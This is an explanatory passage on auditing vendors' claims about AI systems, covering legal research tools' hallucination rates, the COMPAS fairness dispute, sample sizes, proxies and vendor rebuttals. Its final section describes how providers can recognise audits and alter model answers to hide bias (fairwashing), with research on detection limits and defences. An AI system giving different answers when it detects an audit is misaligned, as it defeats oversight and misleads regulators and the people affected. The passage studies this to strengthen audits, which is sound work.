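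"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that did not support what it said. An accurate answer had to be correct and cite sources that supported it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
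| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but none was close to zero by this definition.

LexisNexis used a narrower definition. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company as explaining that "linked" means a user can check the reference through a hyperlink. The Wilgarten citation meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool would also meet it by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's ruling on school segregation.

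LexisNexis's advertisement is therefore false if lawyers take it to mean that the cited cases support the answers, but it may be true if it means only that the links lead to real cases. If the FTC applied the approach that Ferguson took to IntelliVision's "zero bias" claim, LexisNexis would have to support every reasonable reading. The company told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, but gave no figure (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it also publicised the study's finding that its tool had beaten a Thomson Reuters product.

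Thomson Reuters had a better complaint about the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of the company's main research tool, AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, and Thomson Reuters said it was not meant for this kind of research. But the company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. It then granted access, and the researchers added the tool in late May 2024. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

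Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. In those tests, two lawyers graded the answers to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the study's 42%. The company suggested that the researchers had used types of question that its customers rarely ask.

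Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and did not measure the error rate in everyday use. But the tools did best on false-premise questions and worse on the kinds lawyers typically ask, so unusual question types do not obviously explain the gap between the study's 42% accuracy and the company's 90%. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise the 42% only to 67%. The company's reply included neither its questions nor its grades, so outsiders cannot check its figure.

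Even 90% accuracy would leave far more than "nearly zero" errors, but Mike Dahn, the executive who used that phrase, was talking about made-up cases and statutes. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later recommended the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

### Two correct answers about COMPAS

Auditors and vendors may agree on the data but disagree about which measure matters. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years.

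ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures. A score of 5 or more counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

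ProPublica called the software biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. The company equivant rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of high scorers in each went on to reoffend. ProPublica agreed that this rate was the same but repeated that the error rates differed.

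Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. Suppose software scores *N* people, of whom a share *b* reoffend, and its false negative rate is *m*. It correctly flags *Nb*(1 − *m*) people. If *v* is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for each correct one, so

false positives = *Nb*(1 − *m*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Dividing by the *N*(1 − *b*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

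*f* = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

Now give both groups the same predictive value, 60%, and the same false negative rate, 40%, and change only the base rate:

- at 51%, *f* = (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.42
- at 39%, *f* = (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.26

The false positive rates differ by 16 percentage points, though the formula doesn't refer to race. A vendor could instead equalise the error rates, for example at 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. A high score would then be correct 68% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

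An auditor therefore has to say which measure matters and why. A judge deciding how much weight to give a high score needs the predictive value, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova works out how a difference in false positive rates affects defendants if a high score brings a harsher penalty. With ProPublica's figures and a hypothetical penalty of 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about six days longer there, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

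Flaws in the data affected the two arguments differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the records raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It is harder to correct the ground truth, which records arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

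### How many cases are enough

Suppose a vendor claims 98% accuracy and an auditor tests the product on 50 cases. If the product gets 45 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. If the auditor calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of them would contain the true value. The interval excludes 98%, and a product that was 98% accurate would get 45 or fewer right in only about one in 300 such tests, so the auditor can call the claim false.

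If the product gets 48 of 50 cases right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 86% to 99.5%. The result is below the claimed 98%, but a product that met the claim would make at least two errors in about one such test in four, so the auditor has not shown that the claim is false. The same result would not support the claim if the vendor offered it as evidence, because an accuracy of 87% also fits the result.

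Cen and Alur compare this choice of starting point to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes that the claim is true needs enough evidence to reject it. Under the opposite presumption, which is close to the rule in advertising law, the vendor needs enough evidence to establish the claim. A small test often provides too little evidence to do either.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. If their true error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

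*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

In every row of the table, the product fails one group twice as often as the other, but auditors need more cases to show this when the product's error rates are lower. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 portraits because the gaps they found were very large.

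Only people who could suffer the error count towards these totals. A sepsis model can miss cases only among patients who have sepsis, so a hospital comparing its miss rates for men and women needs enough septic patients of each sex. If 2% of stays involve sepsis, the hospital needs 21,500 stays in each group to get 430 cases in each.

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely a test can measure the gap between two groups. A test with 100 people in one group and 10,000 in the other estimates the gap about as precisely as a test with 200 in each. Zaccour and colleagues cite research that found group comparisons very uncertain at the sample sizes typical of machine learning, especially when the groups are unequal. They also cite advice to publish confidence intervals instead of single figures, which few of the vendors in the eight cases did.

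### Twenty subgroups and one alarming result

Two sexes, two skin types and five age bands make 20 subgroups. If an auditor tests each one for an unusual error rate, and the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A vendor could therefore fairly object to a headline based on the worst subgroup alone.

The auditor can compensate by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% by 20 gives each test a false alarm rate of 0.25% and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. But telling a 5% error rate from 10% then takes about 820 cases in each group instead of 430. It often takes less work to name a few subgroups in advance, or to treat a surprising result as a lead and test that subgroup again on new cases. Vendors can also exploit chance by running a product on 20 test sets and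 advertising the best score.

Vendors also tend to present the absence of a significant difference as proof of equal treatment. Suppose a product makes two errors on 50 men and six on 50 women. The difference of eight percentage points is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about three points in the women's favour to 19 points against them. The test was too small to show whether the product treats men and women alike.

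A vendor that claims equality should state how large a difference would still count as equal, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If the limit is two percentage points, the vendor would need to test about 900 people in each group, even if the observed error rate were exactly 5% in both. This rule removes the incentive to run a small test, because a smaller test makes equality harder to show.

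### Guessing who belongs to which group

These calculations depend on knowing which group each person belongs to. Companies often do not record race, so auditors infer it from a proxy such as a surname, an address or a photograph. Even with a proxy that seems accurate, the measured gap between groups can be much smaller than the real one.

Suppose a product makes errors on 20% of a minority group of 100 people and 10% of a majority group of 900. A proxy for group membership labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 180 people as minority, but 90 of them belong to the majority, so the error rate among those 180 is 15%. Among everyone else it is 10.1%. The measured gap is about five points instead of 10, because the mislabelled 10% of the majority makes up half of the people labelled as minority.

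Proxies can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of its white applicants, 40% of its Black applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods and 20% of its other Black applicants. If 60 of its 100 Black applicants live in those neighbourhoods, the true refusal rate for Black applicants is 32%. A proxy based on addresses might identify only those 60, so the auditor would report a refusal rate of 40% and a gap of 20 points instead of 12.

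The auditor cannot tell from the race proxy alone which way the result is wrong. Asking a random sample of people to state their race would show how often the proxy errs, and whether it errs more for people who got a bad result. For some questions, inferred race is the right measure. An employer that discriminates by reading names reacts to the race it infers, so researchers who send out matched applications vary the names.

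### Wrong version, wrong setting, wrong cases

Vendors have seldom shown that an auditor miscounted. They more often reply that the auditor ran the wrong test. Whether that objection is sound depends on what the vendor claimed and what its customers do with the system.

| Reply | Who made it | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The version is out of date | Amazon, Cognitec, LexisNexis | Customers have upgraded, and the auditor presents the result as current |
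| The setting is wrong | Amazon, Epic | Customers use the recommended setting, and it reduces one error without a worse increase in another |
| The product is wrong | Amazon, Thomson Reuters | The claim was about a different product, and the auditor could have tested that one |
| The cases are unusual | Thomson Reuters | The claim was limited to ordinary cases or was an average over them |

A vendor can back up the first reply by submitting the new version for testing. Later tests found that Amazon's and Epic's products had improved. LexisNexis said that an upgrade in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems the researchers had found, but it gave no new error rate. A retest needs new questions, because a vendor can fix its answers to the published ones one by one without improving anything else. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study.

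To support the second reply, the vendor has to report both false positives and false negatives at the setting it prefers. Amazon did not do this for its 99% threshold.

Thomson Reuters' fourth reply could explain how two very different accuracy figures can both be right. Suppose a tool correctly answers 95% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones. Its score would be 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 89.5% on customers' questions if nine in ten of those are routine. A vendor could show whether this explains the gap by publishing its accuracy on each type of question and how often customers ask it. This defence applies only to claims about averages. A claim such as "hallucination-free" or "zero bias" allows no exceptions, so a few clear failures in normal use disprove it.

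Some vendors' replies correct a detail without affecting the result. A 2018 paper in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The vendor, equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 measured people's needs and played no part in the risk score. If so, the paper described the software wrongly, but the scores and arrests used to measure the software's accuracy stay the same.

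### Vendors that recognise the auditor

A test with the right measure and plenty of cases can still mislead if the vendor gives the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get. Regulators often announce their audits in advance, which makes this easier. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then found fewer scams, although Meta had not adopted the systematic checks that would have caught others.

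Several mathematical results show how little an auditor can conclude in this position. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. The vendor knows the queries and the test, and the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. If the vendor manipulates its answers, the audit measures an interface built for the audit instead of the product.

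Outside knowledge helps an auditor only if the vendor doesn't have it too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who checks whether a vendor's answers are plausible, for example by comparing them with a public dataset. It proves that a vendor that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep their test cases secret.

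Keeping test data secret does not fully prevent vendors from deceiving auditors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with private test data, using models that predicted employment from census records or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. The simulated vendors could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 test cases, the auditor could eliminate this deception for an easy task, recognising smiles, but not for the harder ones. Models make many mistakes on hard tasks even without tampering, so altered answers look like ordinary errors.

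A vendor may need to change very few answers to hide a gap between two groups. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a test of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. An auditor who already knew the product's true answers for five of the 400 people would have only about a 2% chance of catching either change.

Their proposed defence makes the vendor answer a much larger set of questions and uses cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. The vendor must then alter answers across the whole set to be confident of passing. In their calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the vendor, but the chance stayed very small for a dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. The real advantage may be smaller, because their formula gives a number of changes that would be enough for the vendor to pass,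 and fewer might also be enough. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other defences, including cryptographic proofs of fairness and checks against an independent source. Most need the vendor's cooperation or a regulator that can compel it.

These are worst-case results for audits in which the simulated vendors knew every query in advance and the auditors measured only whether two groups got favourable answers equally often. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it does not depend on whether the answers are right. A vendor that alters answers to equalise two groups will usually make some answers wrong, and an auditor with reliable ground truth can detect the loss of accuracy.

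If a product is on public sale, an auditor can also ask the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. For a sepsis model, an auditor can use a hospital's stored scores for the same purpose, if they were recorded before the vendor knew anyone would check them.
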